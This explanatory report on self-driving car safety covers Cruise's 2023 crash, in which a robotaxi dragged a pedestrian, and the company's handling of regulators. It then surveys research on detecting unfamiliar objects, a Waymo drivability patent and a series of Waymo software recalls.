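Cruise's taxi was empty when it stopped at a red light in central San Francisco, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman walked against the pedestrian signal into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. She crossed the taxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour, and its driver later fled.

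Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of what followed. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis, along with the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of the company's conduct. Exponent worked from data Cruise supplied, but inspected the car and examined the recordings itself. It found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

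The taxi had tracked the woman correctly for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. A learned model predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not what would happen if they hit each other, so the taxi kept its speed.

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the taxi's software began to label and track her only intermittently as she tumbled over the car. It last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi still responded because its software also detected occupied space ahead, regardless of what filled it. It started to brake and steer right 0.25 seconds before contact, and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour.

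Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided hitting her if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before the collision, which was when she landed in its lane. Yet Exponent suggests in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which would have given the taxi about two seconds to react before it had to brake. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is better supported. It estimates that they take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would probably have hit her too.

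Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He points out that the taxi had earlier accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while the woman was crossing its own lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He argues that this may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to take care, and suggests that a person stuck in the next lane, a collision there and a sudden stop by the Nissan should each have prompted more caution. Cruise staff had called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event, but slowing down near a person in trouble does not require the software to predict how she will fall.

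### How a frontal impact became a side impact

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath. It moved off again about a twentieth of a second later.

Under Cruise's collision protocol, the software detected an impact and estimated how serious it was, based partly on the type of object and which side of the car was hit. For collisions rated more serious, the car made an emergency stop and stayed put. For less serious ones, it pulled over to the outermost lane, away from traffic. Engineers call the aim of such a maneuver a minimal risk condition. As Koopman notes, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

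The software worked out the point of impact from where it had tracked nearby objects just before the collision. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors used for tracking, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

The taxi might still have stayed where it was, since it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was wrong in the stored map, so the software searched for another place to stop. The taxi drove forward at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging the woman.

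One of the cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not label or track them. Her body then interfered with the left rear wheel, which turned by a different amount from the others. A monitor meant to catch mechanical faults, which had no information about a person, detected the difference and stopped the car. This limited her injuries. According to Koopman, the taxi could otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

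### Moving off or staying still

A better classifier would not have prevented the dragging, because the software's estimate of the woman's position was wrong and would have led to the same maneuver even with a perfect label. As a sensible precaution, Cruise's protocol already treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, even one with no label. Exponent concluded that the intermittent labels played no part in the decision to pull over.

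Better tracking, a correct map, or software that used the camera's view of her legs would each have helped by preventing one of the errors in this crash. A rule that kept the car still after it hit anything other than a vehicle, until the software or a person had located what it hit, would also have worked for other sequences of errors, including ones nobody had thought of.

Such a rule can lead to another crash, because it leaves a stationary car in a traffic lane. Cruise's taxis had already angered city officials by blocking streets and getting in the way of emergency crews. In this case, stopping also left the woman trapped under the car. Suppose that driving with a person underneath causes 1,000 points of harm, and staying stopped in the lane causes 10 on average. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1%. An estimate that low would be very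 hard to defend after the car has hit something that could be a pedestrian and lost track of it.

A remote operator could have helped with this decision. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the centre's permission before it moved. Waiting would have kept the lane blocked for only a few more seconds.

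Engineers had chosen the pull-over in advance for a whole category of collisions, so anyone who knew the protocol could predict what the taxi would do after a side impact. It was much harder to foresee that the taxi would treat a person under the front of the car as a side impact.

### Disclosure, recall and closure

Cruise's handling of the aftermath did further damage. The company met officials the next day. By then, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise played or tried to play a video showing this, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof of an intent to deceive. They had interviewed Cruise's staff but not the regulators. Smith (2024),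 in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, partly because of the missing information. Cruise then paused operations nationwide and created the post of chief safety officer. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

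In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, quotes the company's assurance that an updated car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". It does not specify when the new software keeps a car stationary, so an outsider cannot tell whether it would do so whenever the car had lost track of a person, or only in cases that closely resembled this one.

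NHTSA had opened its investigation over concern that Cruise's cars might not be cautious enough around pedestrians. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision. The agency closed the case in January 2025. By then, Cruise had ceased operations and no cars were using its software on public roads.

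## Teaching a vehicle to notice objects it was never trained on

Uber's software could label an object "other" when no other class fitted, but many learned classifiers have no such label. They give every class on a fixed list a raw score, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit for class i. Suppose the list contains only road, car and pedestrian, and an armchair lying in the lane gets logits of 6, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 403, 7 and 3, so the model gives the armchair a probability of about 98% of being road. Because the probabilities on the list must add up to 100%, the model cannot assign any probability to the object being something else.

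*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), shows a lidar model labelling a real armchair as road surface. A planner that relied on this label could steer the car into the chair. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), shows a model labelling a chair as "other vehicle" with high certainty. That error is less dangerous because the car would keep clear of the chair, though it might also wait for the chair to move.

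Both of those models label every point in the scene. An object detector draws boxes only around the things it finds, so if it misses an object, the planner receives no sign that anything is missing. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that detectors learn to treat everything outside the listed classes as background. If a training image contains a sofa and nobody has drawn a box around it, the model learns from that image to ignore sofas.

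### Thresholds on confidence and energy

The simplest method is to treat an object as unknown if its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, choose the threshold that maximises the share of unknown objects below it plus the share of known objects above it. On their simulated street scenes, the best threshold was 0.8, at which the method caught 71% of unknown objects and accepted 83% of known ones. It caught only 61% of unknown objects on a second set of scenes that had different kinds of unknown object.

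A related score is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Neither score helps with the armchair, because a model that assigns 98% probability to "road" has high confidence and low entropy.

The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, −3 and −4, because softmax depends only on the differences within each set. But the second set is much lower overall, which suggests that the object doesn't closely resemble anything on the list. Energy measures this as E = −log Σ exp(zᵢ). It is about −6 for the first set and −1 for the second, so a threshold of −3 would flag only the second object. An armchair that produced high logits would still not be flagged.

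Empty background can also produce low logits. Heo, Park and Park (2026) argue in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* that energy computed from the known classes alone therefore confuses unknown objects with background. Their detector reserves one part of its feature space for known objects and another for unknown ones, computes an energy for each part, and uses the difference. The unknown objects in the training images are unlabelled, so the detector has to learn from its own guesses about which background regions contain them.

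Li and colleagues instead give the model an extra output for each class, to represent things outside that class. Their score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all outputs divided by the sum for the known classes alone. If the known classes supply nearly the whole total, the score is close to zero, and if they supply a tenth of it, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. A further learned weight corrects for classes that are much more common than others. The extra outputs are useful only if the model has examples to train them on, and by definition nobody has examples of the unfamiliar objects the vehicle needs to notice.

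### Training on invented objects

The usual approach is to train the model on made-up examples of unknown objects, a technique called outlier exposure. Li and colleagues make theirs by altering the road in lidar scans. Their program picks a random point on the road, takes the patch around it and generates smooth random noise across the patch. It raises the points where the noise is strongest, keeps the largest connected lump and labels it unknown. The lump deliberately resembles no particular object, because a model trained on fake armchairs might learn to detect only armchairs.

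Another option is to use the real objects that a dataset's labellers left out of its classes. The team tested this too, measuring the results by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged points that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object points that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a point raises recall but usually lowers precision. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall.

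Training on leftover objects alone gave an average precision of 2%, while training on raised road alone gave 67%. Mixing the two and treating both as certain examples gave 11%, but treating the leftovers as probable examples raised it to 74%. The leftovers are mostly rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, so treating them as certain teaches the model to recognize those few shapes instead of unfamiliar objects in general.

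Ilyas and colleagues did the same for camera images. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint them into street photographs. Another model then checked each picture, because the generator sometimes repainted a car where the team had asked for a penguin. The team trained the detector with "unknown" as an additional class, labeled with bounding boxes like the others.

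On a test set of small obstacles on roads, the new detector found 474 of 557 objects, whereas one trained only on ordinary classes found 142. False alarms rose from 144 to 471, so about half of the new detector's alarms were real. Average precision on known objects fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%. In web photographs with crowded groups of strange objects, such as a flock of sheep, the detector found only 57% of the objects. No training image contained more than three invented objects, so the method still depends on the invented objects resembling what the car will meet.

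### Objects without classes, and classes as sentences

A detector can also estimate "objectness", the probability that a box contains an object of any kind. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) looks for signs of objectness inside a pretrained detector. The method divides the sum of the absolute values in the detector's last hidden layer by the number of positive values. The values 4, 0, 0 and 2 give 6/2 = 3, while 2, 1, 2 and 1 give 6/4 = 1.5. Objects tend to produce a few strong responses and so score higher than background.

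This number alone separated unknown objects from background only a little better than confidence did, and it was also high for small fragments and at the edges of the image. The team combined it with confidence and the size and position of the box in a small model, trained on about 400 photographs in which people had labelled unknown objects. The gap between the scores for unknown objects and background, measured by how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, was 0.13 with confidence and 0.54 with the combined model. A box with high objectness and low confidence then counts as an unknown object. The photographs showed everyday scenes rather than roads, so the result may not carry over to a tyre at 60 metres.

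*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses language to detect unknown objects. It builds on CLIP, a model that turns sentences and images into comparable lists of numbers. The researchers train a small network to convert each object found by lidar into a list v close to the list t for a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." They measure closeness by cosine similarity, v·t / (|v||t|), which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On the road, the software compares a new object with one sentence per known class and multiplies the highest similarity by the length of v, |v|. If the result is below a threshold, it labels the object unknown. The researchers typically set the threshold so that 95% of known objects pass.

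*ALOOD* is attractive because nobody has to describe the unknown object. Open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever a written prompt names, do need a description, and Ilyas and colleagues object that nobody could have named an unknown object ahead of time. But *ALOOD* scores only the boxes that the original detector draws. If that detector has learned to ignore sofas, it won't draw a box around one, and *ALOOD* will have nothing to compare with any sentence.

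### Filled space without names

A learned occupancy model can detect an object without identifying it. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels, and the model estimates from camera images, lidar or both how likely each voxel is to be filled. Engineers can produce the training labels from lidar recordings without naming any objects, because the laser pulses passed through the free voxels and ended in the filled ones. Some models also predict a velocity for each filled voxel, which they learn from how the filled space shifts over time.

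The armchair then appears as a block of filled space on the road, and a person pushing a bicycle appears as a block moving sideways. The system attaches velocity to the space instead of a label, so it would keep the velocity through the sort of label changes that made Uber's software discard its record of a pedestrian's movement.

Stanley's grid also marked obstacles without naming them, but it was flat, and its marks came from a written rule about measured heights. A learned 3D grid can represent the free space under a bridge. It can also fill in places the sensors have not measured, such as the far side of a parked van, which Stanley's grid would have recorded as "unknown". But its output is much harder to predict than a height rule's. A learned model may mark an occupied voxel as empty because nothing in its training data looked like the object there, so it still depends on past examples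 even without a list of classes.

Resolution matters too. A grid 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 voxels even with voxels 40 centimetres on a side, and a strip of tyre 15 centimetres thick fills less than half the height of one voxel.

Many occupancy models also assign a class to each filled voxel. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) points out that these models, like ordinary classifiers, tend to force unfamiliar objects into known categories, and adds an anomaly score to each voxel. A wrong class does little harm if the planner avoids all filled space, but more if the planner uses classes to decide what the vehicle may touch.

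### From pasted objects to staged roads

Researchers test these methods on recordings that contain objects missing from the training data. The early camera benchmarks were small. According to the comparison by Nekrasov and colleagues, Fishyscapes (2019) has 275 test images of objects that people placed on roads and 1,000 with objects pasted in by computer. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has 100 test images from the web that show strange objects anywhere in the scene, and 382 that show obstacles staged on the road.

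Besides AP, these tests use the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), which is the share of normal pixels or points that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Lower is better. (Kösel and colleagues use the same name for the reverse measure, the share of unknown objects that pass as known when 95% of known objects pass.)

Scores on the older camera tests are now close to the maximum. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reaches an AP of about 96% on both parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan, with an FPR95 of 0.04% for obstacles on the road. Its method measures how improbable each part of an image is compared with ordinary street scenes, then averages the result over whole objects. On the newer and larger ISSU benchmark, the same method gets 86% for obstacles in video when trained on a different dataset, but only 29% for anomalies elsewhere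 in the scene. It also takes 7.7 seconds per image on the team's hardware, during which a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 100 metres.

*SAFe* reduces false alarms by finding the regions that match "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky" and setting their anomaly scores to the minimum. This usually helps, but it reintroduces the original problem, because the software would erase the alarm if it mistook the armchair for road at this step.

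Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a 2025 dataset from Nekrasov and colleagues, moved the test to lidar. The team drove a car with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar past objects such as buckets, chairs and a surfboard, after checking that the training data contained nothing similar. For the staged scenes, one person placed the objects on a quiet road while two others watched for traffic at either end. Only two of the 70 sequences show objects the team found by chance, one of them a bucket on a highway. The team withholds the labels for 51 sequences and has released the other 19 for validation.

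Lidar makes the task hard because a scan has around 100,000 points, of which perhaps a few dozen belong to the object. STU therefore also scores whole objects, using panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted object counts as a hit if it overlaps a real one by more than half. Overlap is the number of points the two share divided by the number of points in either. PQ is the average overlap of the hits multiplied by hits / (hits + ½ false alarms + ½ misses). A detector that finds 6 of 10 objects, and so misses 4, with 4 false alarms and an average overlap of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 6/10, or 48%.

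The best results so far come from Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*. One part of their model learns to rebuild the features of normal scenes from a few stored patterns, and flags whatever it rebuilds badly as a possible anomaly. Another part learns from artificial outliers, and the two parts correct each other.

| Method | Recordings | AP | FPR95 | PQ |
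|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models combined (Nekrasov and colleagues) | Secret test | 5.2% | 58.1% | 8.8% |
| Raised road patches (Li and colleagues) | Secret test | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| Raised road patches (Li and colleagues) | Validation | 74.2% | 1.4% | 38.6% |
| Rebuilding plus outliers (Jiang and colleagues) | Validation | 90.0% | 0.08% | 60.5% |

This is fast progress for about eighteen months. But Li and colleagues' method scored 13 points lower in AP on the secret recordings than on the open ones, so the newest method may well lose some points too. Both newer methods also have a PQ well below their AP. A model can rank individual points very well and still miss objects or get their outlines wrong, and the planner needs the outlines.

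### One real alarm in 530

Unknown objects are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 object in 10,000 is unknown, and a detector catches 95% of unknown objects and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of a million objects, 100 are unknown, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar objects. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 1 in 530.

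A car that passes 1,000 objects an hour and brakes at every alarm would brake needlessly about 50 times an hour, or once every 72 seconds, but would meet an unknown object only about once every ten hours. Passengers would not tolerate this, and the braking would put the drivers behind at some risk. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.01%.

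The software could wait for a second alarm before braking, but errors tend to repeat because successive images show the same puddle or the same odd kerb. If the errors were independent, two successive images would both be wrong for only 0.25% of familiar objects, and 1 alarm in 29 would be real. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that its model's remaining uncertainty about normal points occurs at the borders between classes such as road and sidewalk, in rare classes and at long range. These conditions would be the same in a second image taken a tenth of a second later.

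Counts from STU show the same effect. The validation recordings contain 193.9 million usable points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), which adds camera context to lidar, flags 20.55 million normal points when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones, so only about 1 in 250 flagged points is anomalous. The figure would be about 1 in 3 at the FPR95 of 0.08% that Jiang and colleagues achieved.

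The detector found 1,531 real objects and raised 331 false alarms, counting whole objects, so 82% of its alarms were real. That is a very good result, but people had put objects on the road for the recordings. If real objects were a thousand times rarer and false alarms just as frequent, about 1 alarm in 220 would be real.

Whether such alarms are usable depends on how the car responds to them. If only 1 alarm in 530 is real, the car responds needlessly more than 500 times for every useful response. Braking hard at each alarm makes sense only if the useful response prevents more harm than all the needless ones cause, which is doubtful when each could lead to a rear-end collision. Easing off the accelerator does much less harm and could well be worthwhile. The car can also ignore alarms far from its path, which removes most of them without reducing safety, as long as the objects stay where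 they are.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm's score measures how different an object looks from the training data, which has little to do with how much damage the object would do. A sheet of black plastic, a paving slab and a closed cardboard box might all set off the alarm with the same score. The car can drive over the plastic but has to avoid the slab, and the right response to the box depends on what is inside.

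Combined with occupancy, an alarm is enough for stopping or steering around the object, but not for driving over it. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can judge an object's weight or stiffness. *SAFe* also groups unknown objects by appearance, which could help engineers decide what to label next. But a car can't determine whether the objects in a group are soft if the group has no name and no history of contact.

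Familiar things can also be dangerous in ways that an anomaly detector is not designed to flag. Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately exclude collisions and unexpected driver behaviour from their dataset. When another car threw the woman in front of Cruise's taxi, the event was unusual, but she was a pedestrian, a class the software had been well trained on.

### Asking only when the answer would change the plan

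If most alarms are false or irrelevant, a car needs a way to choose which ones to investigate. Chen and colleagues propose investigating an alarm only when the answer could improve the car's plan. Their system, SIGMA, runs a fast detector and planner in the car and a slower vision-language model, which interprets images and text, on a remote server.

The on-board detector first marks objects whose confidence is below 0.8. It also estimates the uncertainty in each object's position, and the planner enlarges the object by a matching safety margin. The planner then finds the best path around the enlarged objects and calculates the path's penalty score, J₀, from how far the car strays from its intended route and how much it steers and brakes.

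SIGMA then samples possible arrangements of the objects, plans a new path for each and calculates its cost, J. The expected planning gain is the average of (J₀ − J) / J₀, where J₀ is the cost of the cautious path. Suppose the cautious path has a cost of 100, and three equally likely arrangements would allow paths with costs of 60, 95 and 100. The gains are 40%, 5% and 0%, an average of 15%. If a strange object is on the far pavement, the cost stays at 100 for every sampled position, so the gain is zero however uncertain the detection is.

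The system subtracts one penalty for using the server and another for the delay. It sends a query only if the remainder exceeds a threshold and the reply is expected to arrive before the car reaches the object. The remote model returns "keep", "left" or "right", which software turns into a suggested path. The on-board planner still steers the car and can reject the suggested path as infeasible.

Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in the CARLA driving simulator, on a 110-metre route with seven vehicles and four objects unknown to the on-board detector: two traffic cones, a barrier and a rubbish bin. Over ten runs, the car took an average of 25.9 seconds without the remote model, 24.1 seconds when it queried the model every five seconds, and 22.4 seconds with SIGMA, which cut the number of queries from four to two. At a crossroads with a doghouse and a slow, unfamiliar truck, the car with SIGMA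 overtook the truck and finished in 17.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 seconds when it sent queries at regular intervals. Without the remote model, the car never got through because its safety margins left no path.

In the slower tests, SIGMA's advantage depended on the number of unknown objects. With none or one, regular queries were faster by less than a second. With two, SIGMA was about two seconds faster, and its success rate was more than 6% higher than that of the next best method.

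The principle makes sense for any car with limited time and computing power, but the tests don't resolve its hardest part. SIGMA calculates the gain by varying where the objects are but not what they are. The calculation therefore leaves out the chance that a dark shape is an empty bag the car could drive over, and the remote model's possible answers don't include "drive over it". The screening step also doesn't pass on objects that the detector mislabels with high confidence, and it missed 39% of unknown objects in the second set of scenes.

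The remote detector was trained on all 49 kinds of object in the simulator, including the 11 that the team had left out of the car's training. The experiments therefore show the value of consulting a more broadly trained model at the right moment, but not what happens when an object is new to both models.

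## Waymo: objects to drive over and roads not to enter

A car that detects an unfamiliar object still has to determine whether it can drive over the object. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, holds a patent on software for doing this. The patent describes a plan, while the recall reports Waymo must file with NHTSA describe defects in the software its cars run. Waymo's recalls in 2024 and early 2025 followed collisions with a pickup, a pole, gates and chains. Most of its recalls since then concern cars that went where they had room to drive but were not allowed to.

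### A patent on driving over things

Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe self-driving cars that often stopped abruptly or swerved for objects they could simply have driven over. Their patent application, which dates from October 2016, sets out a method in four steps:

1. The perception software supplies a list of objects with characteristics such as size, shape, speed and texture. The program removes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, because the car should never drive over them.
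2. It selects an object in the car's expected path. It can skip anything about as tall as the bumper or with a jagged shape, which the car should avoid in any case.
3. A learned classifier uses the object's characteristics to estimate whether the car can drive over it without damage.
4. If the car can, it keeps to its path. Otherwise it stops or steers around the object.

A fuller version has four classes. A plastic bag is drivable, a low piece of scrap metal is drivable if the car straddles it, and a brick is not drivable. A squirrel is not drivable but is likely to move away, so the car slows down to give it time to do so.

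The classifier assigns a confidence value to each class, and each class has its own threshold. The thresholds suggested in the application are 0.9 for "drivable", 0.8 for "drivable if straddled", and 0.25 for "not drivable", which is low so that doubtful objects count as obstacles. A car that used this method to drive over an object no engineer had listed would be exploiting a novel affordance, which Stanley could not do with its height test.

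The method's safety depends on its first step. If perception fails to recognise a person lying in the road, the height check doesn't help, because the person is lower than the bumper, and the classifier has to assess something the filter should have removed. Such a failure is plausible, since Uber's software labelled a pedestrian "other" shortly before hitting her, and Cruise's lost its label for a woman as she fell.

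### Labels from watching traffic

Ferguson and colleagues propose getting the training labels by observing traffic. If the car or a nearby vehicle drives over an object, the object counts as drivable. If a vehicle slows down, changes lanes or steers around the object, the object counts as not drivable. The other two labels come from vehicles that straddle an object and animals that run away.

This supplies examples of obstacles without any collisions, as human routes did for Crusher. But the label records what a driver did, while the car has to predict what would happen on contact. A driver may hit a brick she never noticed, or swerve around an empty bag because she couldn't tell it was empty. Her vehicle may also have more clearance than the car that learns from her driving.

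Drivers also avoid traffic cones, so the classifier would probably learn to avoid them too, without any information about what they mean. But it would learn nothing about the space between two cones, because the method only classifies individual objects.

The US patent office granted the patent, number 10,203,696, in February 2019, and a European patent followed in May 2023, according to the European Patent Office's *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). A grant does not show that Waymo's cars use the method, since companies can patent ideas they never build, and the application contains no test results. The best public hint that the fleet uses something related is a 2024 recall report that mentions a "damage score" for objects.

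### Braking for a bag, or hitting a brick

The car can err by braking hard for a harmless bag or by driving over something solid. The harm from hitting something solid rises roughly with the square of the car's speed, as the energy of the impact does. The risk from braking needlessly depends mostly on whether another car is close behind.

Suppose the penalty for hitting a brick at 25 miles an hour is 100 points. At 65 miles an hour the impact has 6.76 times the energy, so let the penalty be 676. The penalty for hard braking is 1 point with nobody behind and 50 with a car close behind at freeway speed. Braking is worthwhile if the probability that the object is a brick is greater than the penalty for braking divided by the penalty for hitting a brick.

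| Situation | Cost of braking | Cost of hitting a brick | Brake if the chance of a brick is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, empty street | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 65 mph, nobody behind | 1 | 676 | 0.15% |
| 65 mph, car close behind | 50 | 676 | 7.4% |

A fixed threshold of 0.9 lets the car drive over an object with up to a 10% chance of not being drivable, which is too high in all three situations. The costs are invented, but the right threshold would differ between situations under any plausible costs.

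Ferguson and colleagues mention a better alternative, in which the software would calculate how strongly to brake from the confidence value, the size of the object, the speed limit, and the distance and speed of the car behind. The robotaxi would then slow gently for a doubtful object instead of stopping abruptly. The same estimate could help predict what other drivers will do. For example, a driver in the next lane may swerve into the robotaxi's lane to avoid a brick.

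### Eight recalls

A recall in the US is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can usually change their software remotely, so the cars may stay in service during a recall. ABC13 Houston initially reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 cars off the road, but later corrected the error.

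| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | Incidents listed | What mainly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Towed pickup | 444 | 2 collisions | Predicting motion |
| June 2024 | Utility pole | 672 | 1 collision | Weighing damage |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Detecting the object or responding to it |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Predicting intentions and ranking rules |
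| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 car entered water | Weighing damage |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 cars entered | Grasping or ranking a closure |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents | Probably grasping or ranking a closure |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | Apparently 4,488 | 1 collision | Keeping to an instruction |

The last column is an interpretation of the causes, based on Waymo's descriptions of the defects and events. In the first six reports, Waymo left the cause field empty or marked it as not reported.

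### The pickup, the pole and the chains

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on the right, where a Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

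Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to software that wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The pickup's rearmost wheels pointed to one side, and it did not follow in line behind the truck towing it. The software presumably predicted that it would move as vehicles normally do, much as Uber's software predicted that anything it labelled a vehicle would follow its lane. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

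The arrangement was surely "exceptionally rare", as Waymo said. But its cars all ran the same software, so any of them that came up behind this tow truck was liable to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's misjudgement does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

The second recall followed a collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. The car was empty and pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this kind of collision required four conditions:

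- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the stored map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole made the car keep away.

The software must have detected the pole, because it gave the pole a score, but it misjudged how much harm a collision would do. The patented method, as written, would have avoided this mistake. A utility pole is far taller than a bumper, so the car would have treated it as an obstacle without using the classifier. Either the fleet's software had no such height rule, or something overrode it.

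Waymo improved its software's response to poles and added hard edges in front of them to its maps. The edges work even if the software scores a pole wrongly, but only for poles that have been mapped. A commentary on a safety blog, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), raises the wider concern that maneuvers to end a trip abnormally are hard to get right because the car's equipment may be failing at the time, although nothing suggests a malfunction in Phoenix.

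Collisions with gates and chains continued for longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven since December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more to the agency, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused injuries. A chain across a driveway is thin enough for most laser pulses to miss, much like the wire that trapped a vehicle in DARPA's 2004 race.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the 16 collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or the software's response to the detection, without specifying how many resulted from each. The repair depends on the cause. Waymo would need to improve the sensors if they missed a chain, but would need to make the planner more cautious if it discounted a chain that the sensors had detected.

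Waymo replied that it had identified such barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA got involved. It installed the new software between 7 November and 26 December 2024, and wrote that this "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last collision happened during those weeks, and the report does not specify whether that car already had the update.

### A rule that sent cars past school buses

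Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while children might still be crossing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software that worked badly together. One was an existing feature that kept cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other was a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car out of the way, past the stop arm.

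The cars had already responded to the bus, so a sharper view of it would not have helped. Their error was in predicting the intended path of the bus or another vehicle. The behaviour came from a combination of sensible rules, as it did when a dust cloud trapped Boss in 2007. An engineer could have worked out from the priority feature alone that it might conflict with the duty to wait. Foreseeing that a new prediction model would cause the conflict would have been much harder, but rerunning a large set of school-bus encounters on each new release would have had a good chance of exposing it.

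The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then kept going. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the defect, with all the citations coming from the following eight weeks. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed a correction on all 3,067 cars that ranked staying stopped for a school bus above making way for another vehicle.

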